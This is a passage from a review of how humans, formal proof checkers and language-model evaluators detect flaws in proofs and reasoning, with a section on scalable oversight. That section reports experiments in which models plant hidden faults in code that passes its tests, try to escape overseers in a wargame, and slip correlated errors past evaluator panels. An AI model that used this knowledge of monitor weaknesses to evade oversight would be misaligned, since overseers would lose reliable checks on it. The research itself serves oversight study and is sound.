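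In the argument about primes, the researchers counted how often readers looked back at the previous line and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a justification than at steps that did not, such as a definition. For students, the difference was 5.0. These counts may exaggerate how selective the mathematicians were, since six steps needed a justification and only two did not. Even so, the pattern fits the idea that mathematicians look for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next.

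Mathematicians' own accounts of their methods are less reliable. Several of Weber's participants said that they first read through a proof quickly for its overall structure. On average, the mathematicians at Loughborough had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so with these proofs. The proofs were short, though, and mathematicians may read a 30-page paper differently.

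Weber recorded what his participants said as they read, and analysed 225 occasions when a mathematician had to judge a line. The mathematicians accepted the line at once on 122 occasions, rejected it on 20 and could not decide on six. On the other 77, they were unsure at first but then persuaded themselves that the line was right. They proved it in 15 of these cases, used an informal argument in 33 and relied on examples in 19. In six of the 19, they looked for a counterexample and did not find one, and in two they checked a single case.

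If experts often test a line on small numbers, then a false line should be harder to catch when its smallest counterexample is large. A reader who tries the false line about primes on 5, 9 and 13 will find the problem on the second attempt. But n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 and first fails at 40, so a reader could try many small values without finding the error in a proof that assumed it was always prime. The size of the smallest counterexample could measure subtlety without depending on human readers, as search depth does in chess. Researchers would still have to test whether it predicts what people miss.

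### When experts disagree about what counts as a flaw

Plotting a detection curve requires knowing which proofs are flawed, and the gap argument shows how hard that can be to decide. All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw how to fill the gap. A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, so if 3 divides n × n, it divides n. The mathematicians disagreed about whether a student could leave this out. One reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class already knew the fact about primes, so the student must not have been entitled to use it. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said that it depended on what the class had already proved.

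At Loughborough, 78% of the students and 58% of the mathematicians rejected the gap argument. Which group looks more skilled depends on whether the argument is counted as flawed. If it is flawed, these are hit rates, and detection seems to fall with skill. If it is sound, they are false-alarm rates, and the mathematicians did better. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but researchers running a larger study would still have to decide whether the argument is flawed.

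In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and two results suggest that they had different standards, not just different levels of care. Those who accepted the proof usually kept to their verdict after seeing a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. If they had only overlooked the problem, pointing it out should have changed their minds. Applied mathematicians were also more likely to accept the proof than pure mathematicians.

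The calculus argument that split the Loughborough mathematicians evenly shows how standards can differ. It finds the integral of 1/x by taking the usual formula for the integral of xᵏ and letting k approach −1, where the formula is undefined. One mathematician objected that the argument did not make clear which definitions of e and the logarithm it used. Some textbooks define the logarithm as this integral, which leaves little to prove. Another mathematician thought the argument was probably valid but relied on many hidden assumptions.

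Mathematicians agree much more closely on ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% agreed about three of them, accepting two textbook-style proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples. Of the same mathematicians, 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one.

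These results seem to conflict with those of the five Loughborough mathematicians who rejected the valid argument about multiples of 3. They probably rejected it because it was a student's work and awkwardly written. The one mathematician in Weber's study who rejected it did so because of how its first three lines were presented. Some readers may in effect have been grading the student's work. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context*, found that mathematicians' responses to student work depended on the goals of the course, the instructor's expectations and the type of assessment.

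Mistakes in the answer key make skill appear to matter less than it does. Suppose that experts catch 95% of real flaws and novices 50%, and that both groups object to 5% of sound arguments. If a fifth of the arguments the researchers labeled flawed are sound, the measured detection rates will be 77% for experts and 41% for novices. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 36.

Researchers could avoid much of the trouble by telling readers which theorems an author may assume, and by asking for both a verdict and the step that worries them. Weber's eight mathematicians disagreed about whether the gap mattered, but with these instructions they would have agreed about where it was.

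### Language models as proof graders

Early attempts to have language models grade proofs went badly. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had both human experts and two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, grade several models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The model graders awarded up to 20 times as many points as the experts. Almost all the solutions were seriously flawed, so most of the extra points came from flaws that the model graders missed or excused.

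Better graders followed within months. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, contains more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and graded by human judges. The best model grader tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for human judges. After training on the corpus, a model with only 8 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini. A model's grading skill therefore depends on training for the task as well as on general ability.

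The 85% is a percentage correct, so it depends on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If half of the proofs were flawed, it could come from a hit rate of 70% with no false alarms, or from a hit rate of 100% with a false-alarm rate of 30%. All these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current graders can do.

Reliable human verdicts are scarce in research mathematics. In the First Proof project, a team of mathematicians tests AI systems on research-level problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model in the second round got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, who conceived the project, said that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

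That round had ten problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 problems. Less than a day later, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

A wrong sign can invalidate a proof. It is easy to understand once someone points it out but harder to find, because the reader must be able to follow a specialised calculation and be willing to check its routine steps. The withdrawals do not show what fraction of the flawed manuscripts were caught, since nobody knew how many contained errors.

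### What a formal proof checker changes

About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Such code is usually written in Lean. An author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step against fixed logical rules. The author can also use results from Mathlib, a large shared library of theorems that the kernel has already checked.

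Once a proof is in this form, the detection rate for invalid steps is 100% at every skill level. A first-year student who runs Lean will detect the flaw in the argument about primes as reliably as a number theorist, without knowing that 9 is a counterexample or even what a prime is. Lean rejects line 3 because no valid proof of it exists.

Lean also settles the dispute about the gap argument, at least on correctness. The author must give the reason, but can do so in one line by citing the Mathlib theorem that a prime dividing a product divides one of its factors. A teacher might still refuse to give credit for that line.

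If Lean accepts a proof, the steps are valid, but a proof that Lean rejects may only be missing some routine detail. Almost any proof in an ordinary journal would fail if someone translated it into Lean word for word, so treating every such failure as a flaw would produce a very high false-alarm rate. A person or an AI system still has to fill in the missing details.

A flaw can also get past a careless user in a few ways. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof they have not finished, and gives a warning when they do. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader who knows to ask for the list will find the added one. The kernel might have a bug, so people check important results with several independently written programs.

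In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

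Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed by computer both the result and a 76,000-line version that appeared a few days later. The shorter version may be much more useful to people who want to understand the proof. When a computer checks for invalid steps, the proof's length affects only the running time.

### Checking that the formal statement is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the theorem the author had in mind. Suppose an author wants to formalise the theorem about primes. A correct version is that for every number N, there is a larger number p such that p is prime *and* p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If the author writes an arrow, which means "implies", instead of "and", the statement becomes that for every N, there is a larger number p such that *if* p is prime, then it leaves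 a remainder of 1.

The second version is trivially true, because p can be any number that is not prime, and the condition then never applies. Lean will correctly accept a very short proof of it, although the proof has nothing to do with the infinitude of primes. To notice the error, a reader needs to know some logic and how to read Lean, but hardly any number theory.

Other misstatements come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A mathematician who has never used Lean could easily misread a formula that depends on these rules, while an experienced Lean programmer could miss a slight error in a definition from an unfamiliar field. Formalisation therefore leaves a smaller checking task that requires different skills. Instead of the proof, the reader has to check the statement and the definitions it uses, which may take up a page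 or two even if the proof runs to millions of lines.

The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case. Mathlib contained a short formal statement of it long before anyone had a proof. The statement requires every point where the zeta function equals zero to have a real part of 1/2, except for the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the number 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to give it a value. A reader who has studied complex analysis can check these conditions and then the definition of the zeta function.

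Misstatements are common in less prominent work. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the 488 mathematics problems in miniF2F, which developers use to test theorem-proving systems. Some of these discrepancies were simplifications rather than outright errors, so probably a smaller share of the statements would let a wrong or trivial answer through.

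This figure measures how often misstatements occur, not how often readers notice them. However, researchers had used miniF2F, which dates from 2021, for about four years. Most users may have run their systems on the problems without closely comparing the two versions.

Researchers could measure a detection curve for misstatements by showing people pairs of informal and formal statements, some with planted discrepancies, and recording each person's experience with Lean separately from their knowledge of the subject. The answer key would be easier to defend than one for prose proofs, because Lean could confirm many of the discrepancies. For example, a researcher who plants the arrow in the theorem about primes can show that the altered statement has a trivial proof.

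Readers can use a similar test without knowing where the error is, by trying to derive a familiar consequence from the formal theorem. The correct version immediately implies that some prime above 100 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Nobody could derive this using only the version with the arrow, and the failed attempt would prompt the reader to recheck the statement.

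## Language models checking the work of other language models

Studies of human evaluators usually give the same flawed work to different judges. With language models, researchers can also vary who made the flaw, because the same model can be an author in one test and an evaluator in the next. They have found that the same evaluator catches most of one author's errors and few of another's.

### Errors by weak and strong authors

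Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and evaluators. The models attempted 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language reasoning problems, 64 times each. Every model then judged a sample of solutions from all 15 models, usually four right and four wrong for each solver and problem. The evaluator received the problem and the solution but not the official answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

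The study's "true negative rate" is the hit rate, the share of wrong solutions that the evaluator rejects. The false-alarm rate is one minus the study's "true positive rate".

In mathematics, the evaluator Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak author, but 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. In all three fields, nearly every evaluator caught a smaller share of errors when the author was stronger.

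Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in hit rates to the kind of error that stronger authors make. Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, but difficulty does not explain the fall, because the comparison covered only problems that every author had got wrong at least once. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the chance that two numbers, each drawn from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the chance was 100%. This solution contradicts itself, so an evaluator can reject it without knowing that the right answer is 13/18. In a sample of almost 99,000 wrong solutions, such contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing answers became rarer as authors became stronger. Strong authors more often overlook a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

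Wrong official answers could produce a similar pattern, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall in detection. If the official answer is wrong, a strong author's right answer counts as an error, and an evaluator that accepts it appears to have missed an error. If Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of each author's real errors and rejected 5% of right answers, about 80% of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be right answers to explain the whole fall.

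A change of criterion is harder to rule out. False-alarm rates also fell as authors became stronger, approaching zero for the best ones, so evaluators accepted more of the strong authors' solutions, whether right or wrong. This may be because coherent, well-written solutions are persuasive even when they are wrong. If Qwen2.5-72B's false-alarm rate was 10% for the weak author and 2% for the strong one, its sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.75 to 1.10. If the second rate was about 0.3%, d′ did not fall at all.

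### Evaluator skill on hard, medium and easy problems

Zhou and colleagues measured an evaluator's skill by the share of problems it could solve itself. They measured its judgment by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong solutions it rejected and the share of right solutions it accepted. Guessing gives 50%. Across all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with skill. The relationship changed when they grouped the problems by how often the 15 models solved them.

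| Problems | Share of attempts that succeed | How accuracy changes with the evaluator's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics, levels off at about 65%. In the other fields, hardly changes |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily until the evaluator solves about 90% of the problems, then steeply |

On hard problems, even the best evaluators often could not find the answer. In one group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

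The steep rise on easy problems may come partly from measuring skill as the percentage of problems solved. An evaluator that improves from solving 90% of problems to solving 99% multiplies its odds of success by 11, as does one that improves from 45% to 90%. The first improvement covers only 9 percentage points, so any accompanying gain in judgment looks abrupt. Solve rates near 100% can also hide differences between evaluators. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points.

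A harder problem does not necessarily make a flaw harder to detect. As problems became harder, evaluators raised more false alarms, but their hit rates showed no clear trend. This seems to be because evaluators often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly gave 1/3, but GPT-4o worked out 1/5 and rejected it. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms involved a mistake in its own working.

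This habit can make an evaluator worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the evaluator always picks a wrong one. It will reject every right answer, and it will accept a wrong answer whenever the author picked the same one, which happens half the time if the two wrong options are equally popular. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%. Zhou and colleagues found accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning problems and explained it this way.

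GPT-4o was a better evaluator than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the models they checked got stronger. In language reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B even caught a larger share of the errors made by the strongest model they checked, although GPT-4o was still slightly more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms.

The effect of the author's strength persisted with a 235-billion-parameter evaluator, with two other sets of instructions, and with two models that reason at length before answering. Unlike the other evaluators, the long-reasoning models had higher hit rates on easier problems.

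### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They had up to 14 models play each role against one another and recorded how often each overseer beat each opponent. They then gave each model two ratings, one for each role, chosen so that the win rates predicted by the Elo formula matched the recorded ones as closely as possible.

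They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their proposed curve has two plateaus. If g is the general rating, the rating in the game is

- E₁ when g is below g₁,
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂,
- E₂ when g is above g₂.

Below g₁ a model cannot play the game at all, and above g₂ it cannot get any better at it. The researchers tested the curve on a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16 on the way. As predicted, ratings levelled off for models that had discovered this strategy, because they could not improve further.

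The four main games were more like oversight. The table's last column gives the overseer's predicted chance of success against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of a higher general rating | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret killer through discussion | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
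| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters' answers | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Code | Inspect a program for a hidden fault | Opponents improve quickly, overseers hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a narrated story | Overseers improve, opponents do not | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but this may be partly because a judge could succeed 50% of the time by tossing a coin. A player acting at random would almost never win the other games.

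The researchers also extended the fitted lines beyond the data to make these predictions, assuming that the lines would not plateau. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart.

The percentages already include the benefit of chaining, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result. Suppose the final opponent's general rating is 500 points above the first overseer's, game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind in the game and succeeds 15% of the time. With one model halfway between, each of the two overseers is 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the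 time, so both succeed 18% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the overall success rate to 16%, because every step must succeed.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent and that a model which passes one step can be fully trusted in the next. The result is too optimistic if small flaws pass unnoticed and accumulate along the chain. It is too pessimistic if the same situations are easy or hard for every overseer, because successes then tend to occur together.

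### Why stronger models' code faults were no harder to find

In the code game, the opponent had to change a correct program so that it still passed its ordinary tests but gave a wrong result on an input the opponent chose. Stronger models succeeded more often, but their successful faults were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that stronger models' errors were much harder to catch.

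Selection could explain much of the difference. In the code game, a fault counted only if the altered program passed its tests, which removed the clumsiest attempts. Zhou and colleagues counted every wrong solution, including those that contradicted themselves. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of errors that come with a visible slip and 17% of errors in otherwise coherent work. If 70% of a weak author's errors include a slip and none of a strong author's do, the hit rates are 68% and 17%, the same as Qwen2.5-72B's. If a filter removed every error with a slip, both rates would be 17%. Zhou and colleagues have already labelled such slips in their sample, so they could test this by comparing authors on the remaining errors.

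The flaws also differ in origin. The mathematical errors were natural, and the reasoning that misled their author may also mislead the evaluator. The code faults were planted in programs that someone else had written correctly. They served no purpose in the program, and the overseers knew to look for something hidden. Engels and colleagues add that the faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. Even a strong model may have few places to put a subtle fault in a short program.

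Results from another task suggest that flaws meant to deceive are not always the hardest to detect. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three language models looked for invented references. They caught 66% to 73% of the false references generated by GPT-5.1, but 92% to 100% of those designed to fool a checker. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore test an evaluator on errors from the model it will check, not on synthetic errors or another model's.

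The code result also casts doubt on the overseer's predicted success rate of 10.0%. An opponent wins only if its fault works and the overseer misses it. If the overseer misses half of all working faults, however strong the opponent, then opponents can win at most half the time. The overseer's success rate could fall to 10% only if it missed at least 90% of working faults. The fitted line for opponents should therefore level off unless much stronger models also make subtler faults.

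Finally, the game's win rate is not a detection curve, because it counts verdicts on faulty programs only.

### A simple signal that models miss

A hit rate can also be low because the evaluator lacks the information needed to detect the flaw. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models to check whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. For example, the assistant might state a delivery address when asked for one. If the address is plausible, no evaluator can tell from the reply alone whose it is, so even a skilled one can only guess. But if the assistant gives the address as "O+", a blood group, something has clearly gone wrong.

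Let λ be the share of leaks in which the value has the wrong type. An evaluator that flags exactly those values has a hit rate of λ and no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + λ)/2. Xu proves that no evaluator can do better from the reply alone. When every leak involved a value of the wrong type (λ = 1), a 20-line program reached the maximum of 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

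Adding one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was of the right kind for the request, raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. If the models' two kinds of error were equally common, d′ rose from about 0.5 to about 2. As expected, the sentence made no difference when the leaked values were plausible, because there was nothing in the reply to notice.

To detect plausible leaks, the models needed more information and a rule for using it. One source of information was the customer's true details. Another was a second run of the same request with other customers' data changed. If the reply changed with that data, it must have depended on it. The table gives balanced accuracy.

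| Information | Without a comparison rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The reply and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The reply and the true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the models had to imagine the second run. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four possible values. They usually repeated the value they had already seen.

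Xu found no clear link between a model's general capability and how much of the simple signal it missed. The rank correlation was 0.15, but with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. A correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so skill could still matter a good deal in this task. The effect of the added sentence is stronger evidence, because the same models did much better without becoming more capable.

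An earlier version of Xu's own test materials also had a flaw, which two leading models missed when they approved it. The other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a pattern that an evaluator could have exploited without understanding the task. No single pair looked wrong, but a simple statistical test over all the pairs would have revealed the pattern. Correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

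### Errors that author and evaluator share

An evaluator is likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. To measure how alike two models' errors are, researchers have to allow for chance. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions, independently of each other, will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. A standard measure of similarity is

(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches).

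If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). These are correlations, and the researchers could not make a model's errors less similar while keeping its ability fixed.

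Shared errors affect the hit rate most directly when an evaluator solves the problem and compares answers. Let r be the chance that the evaluator gets the problem right when the author has got it wrong. If the evaluator is wrong too, let s be the chance that it reaches the same wrong answer. It misses the author's error only in that last case, so

hit rate = 1 − (1 − r) × s.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) estimated s from the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. If r is 50%, this lowers the hit rate from 83% to 70%. The false-alarm rate does not change, because it depends only on how often the evaluator is wrong when the author is right.

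A detection curve based on skill alone fails when evaluators share the author's errors. Two evaluators may each solve 80% of all problems, but of the problems that a particular author fails, one may solve 70% and the other 30%. If each evaluator flags any answer that differs from its own, and gives the author's wrong answer on 60% of the problems they both fail, the first catches 82% of that author's errors and the second catches 58%. An evaluator's overall skill doesn't determine how many of the author's failed problems it solves or how often it makes the same mistake.

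Greater skill may make the problem worse, because models' remaining errors seem to become more alike as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

### Checking one's own work and one's relatives'

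The effect of an evaluator's skill can depend on which model wrote the work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how models checked their own solutions, solutions by other models in the same family, and solutions by models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their own family, but a slightly larger share of those from other families.

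When a model checks its own work, a stronger evaluator is also a stronger author, so the author's strength could explain the fall. That explanation works less well when models check others in their family, because the strongest model in a family judges only weaker ones. Lu and colleagues also found that many newer models check their work as they write it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If an error remains after such a check, the model has already missed it once.

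Separating these effects requires every evaluator to judge errors by every author. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. The evaluators did not know who had written an answer. The analysis can be written as

log-odds of catching the error = u − v − w,

where u describes the evaluator, v describes how hard the author's errors are to catch, and w applies only when the author and the evaluator are the same model. The first two terms are the Rasch model, with an author in place of a single flaw.

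All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After allowing for the first two terms, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, an evaluator that catches 40% of other models' errors would catch 7% to 22% of its own.

When the models solved the problem again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they reached the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time, so they were probably not just favouring their own style. Jin and colleagues did better by having the model identify a visible difference between two possible answers and then look for that feature in the image without seeing either answer.

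The Elo fit by Engels and colleagues describes each result only by the difference between two ratings, so it cannot represent an overseer that does unusually badly against models from its own family. Similarity between models from the same family may also have exaggerated the fall from 0.68 to 0.17, because the evaluator and the strong author were both Qwen models, while the weak author was a Llama model. The fall also occurred with evaluators from other families, so this similarity cannot fully explain it.

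### Panels of evaluators

Several studies have measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of evaluators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For n evaluators with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent evaluators is

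n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With nine evaluators this gives 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of the pairs.

Evaluators could make the same errors because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by grouping the pairs according to how much 100 human readers had disagreed about them. Differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and an independent panel's, or 13.5% with finer groups. But the sentences that human readers disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty could explain more of the gap than these figures suggest.

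Models from different families are more useful on a panel than models from the same family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), pairs of evaluators that differed only in the random starting point of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average for different models was 0.24. These differences are modest, so choosing evaluators from several companies reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

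### Evidence from newer models

The models that Zhou and colleagues and Engels and colleagues tested are now weak, and no published study appears to have repeated either experiment with the leading models of 2026. Their hit rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would catch. The effect of the authoring model's strength is more likely to persist, since it concerns the relation between two models, but this is a conjecture.

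Language models still make the same errors as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

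Newer evaluators can also reject too much valid work, the opposite of the error seen in the earlier studies. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of bad work but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid work. In one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to cheat the check, but they rejected 77% of valid solutions too.

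These programs are a different kind of evaluator from a model that reads a solution and gives a verdict, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. A proper repetition would have current models judge one another's natural errors, along with enough sound work to compare the evaluators at the same false-alarm rate. Fifteen models make 225 author-evaluator pairs. Measuring each pair's hit rate to within about 5 percentage points would require almost 400 flawed solutions per pair, or about 86,000 judgments, plus a similar number of judgments of sound work.

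Collecting the errors may be harder than collecting the judgments. The strongest current models probably make few mistakes on the problems Zhou and colleagues used, and some of what look like mistakes would be errors in the answer key. Researchers would need harder problems whose answers a computer can check.

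## What changes detection when skill stays the same

A detection curve predicts well only if an evaluator of a given skill has a similar hit rate across settings. Language models fail this condition, since the same evaluator can catch most of a weak author's errors but few of a strong author's. The hit rate also depends on factors such as the wording of the question, the evaluator's existing opinion and how rare flaws are. Some of these factors change how well the evaluator can tell flawed actions from sound ones, while others mainly change how readily the evaluator flags anything.

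### The question asked and the type of flaw

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in AI-written explanations of moral judgments. Each explanation discussed a picture and a short description of a situation, then judged whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers either removed a necessary step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. They showed each of 800 online workers one explanation and asked whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

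| Explanation | People who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |

Readers saw randomly assigned explanations, so differences in skill between the groups are unlikely to explain these results. An omission is harder to notice because nothing on the page is wrong. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, as some mathematicians did with the gap argument about multiples of 3.

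Park and colleagues also tested how the wording of the instructions affects a model's detection of the same flaws. One prompt asked only whether there was an error, the same question the human participants were asked. Another defined the three kinds of flaw, and the last also told the model to check for a missing premise.

| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
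|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| With a specific check for omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

For omissions, d′ rose from about 0.3 with the general question to about 1.6 with the definitions. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, this means the typical omission was beyond the model's skill with the general question but well within it with the definitions. With the specific check, the model caught still more omissions, but it also objected to half of the sound explanations, so d′ fell to about 1.3.

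The 79% may be too high for omissions in general. When the researchers planted a flaw, they kept the altered explanation only if a model given their definitions could find it, which would have removed some of the subtlest omissions. A reviewer also has to suspect a type of flaw before asking about it, so reviewers are least able to use this kind of prompt for flaws that nobody expects.

In another test, repeating the question helped less than expected. A model examined 50 explanations with omissions five times each and caught the omission in 28.4% of attempts. If the omissions had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have caught about 81% of them at least once. It caught only 42% at least once, so it apparently caught some omissions often and others hardly ever.

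### An opinion formed before checking

Park and colleagues gave half of the explanations a verdict that matched the consensus of human judges and the other half the opposite verdict. When an explanation was sound, average agreement with its verdict on a seven-point scale was 5.9 if the verdict matched the consensus and 2.5 if it opposed it.

| Explanation | Errors reported, verdict matches consensus | Errors reported, opposite verdict |
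|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |

People flagged flawed explanations much more often when they disliked the conclusion, but they also flagged more sound ones, and d′ was no higher for any of the three types of flaw. Disagreement seems to have made people readier to object without helping them tell good reasoning from bad. Without the sound explanations, this would have looked like better detection. Some people may also have counted the conclusion itself as an error, which the question arguably allowed.

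A confident tone had a smaller effect. People reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures appear to include sound explanations, since the average for flawed ones alone was about 58%. So they don't show whether confident wording made flaws harder to notice or only made people less willing to report errors.

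Reading an AI system's answer can also give people an opinion before they check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a language model and then revised their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it had answered three of the four questions correctly.

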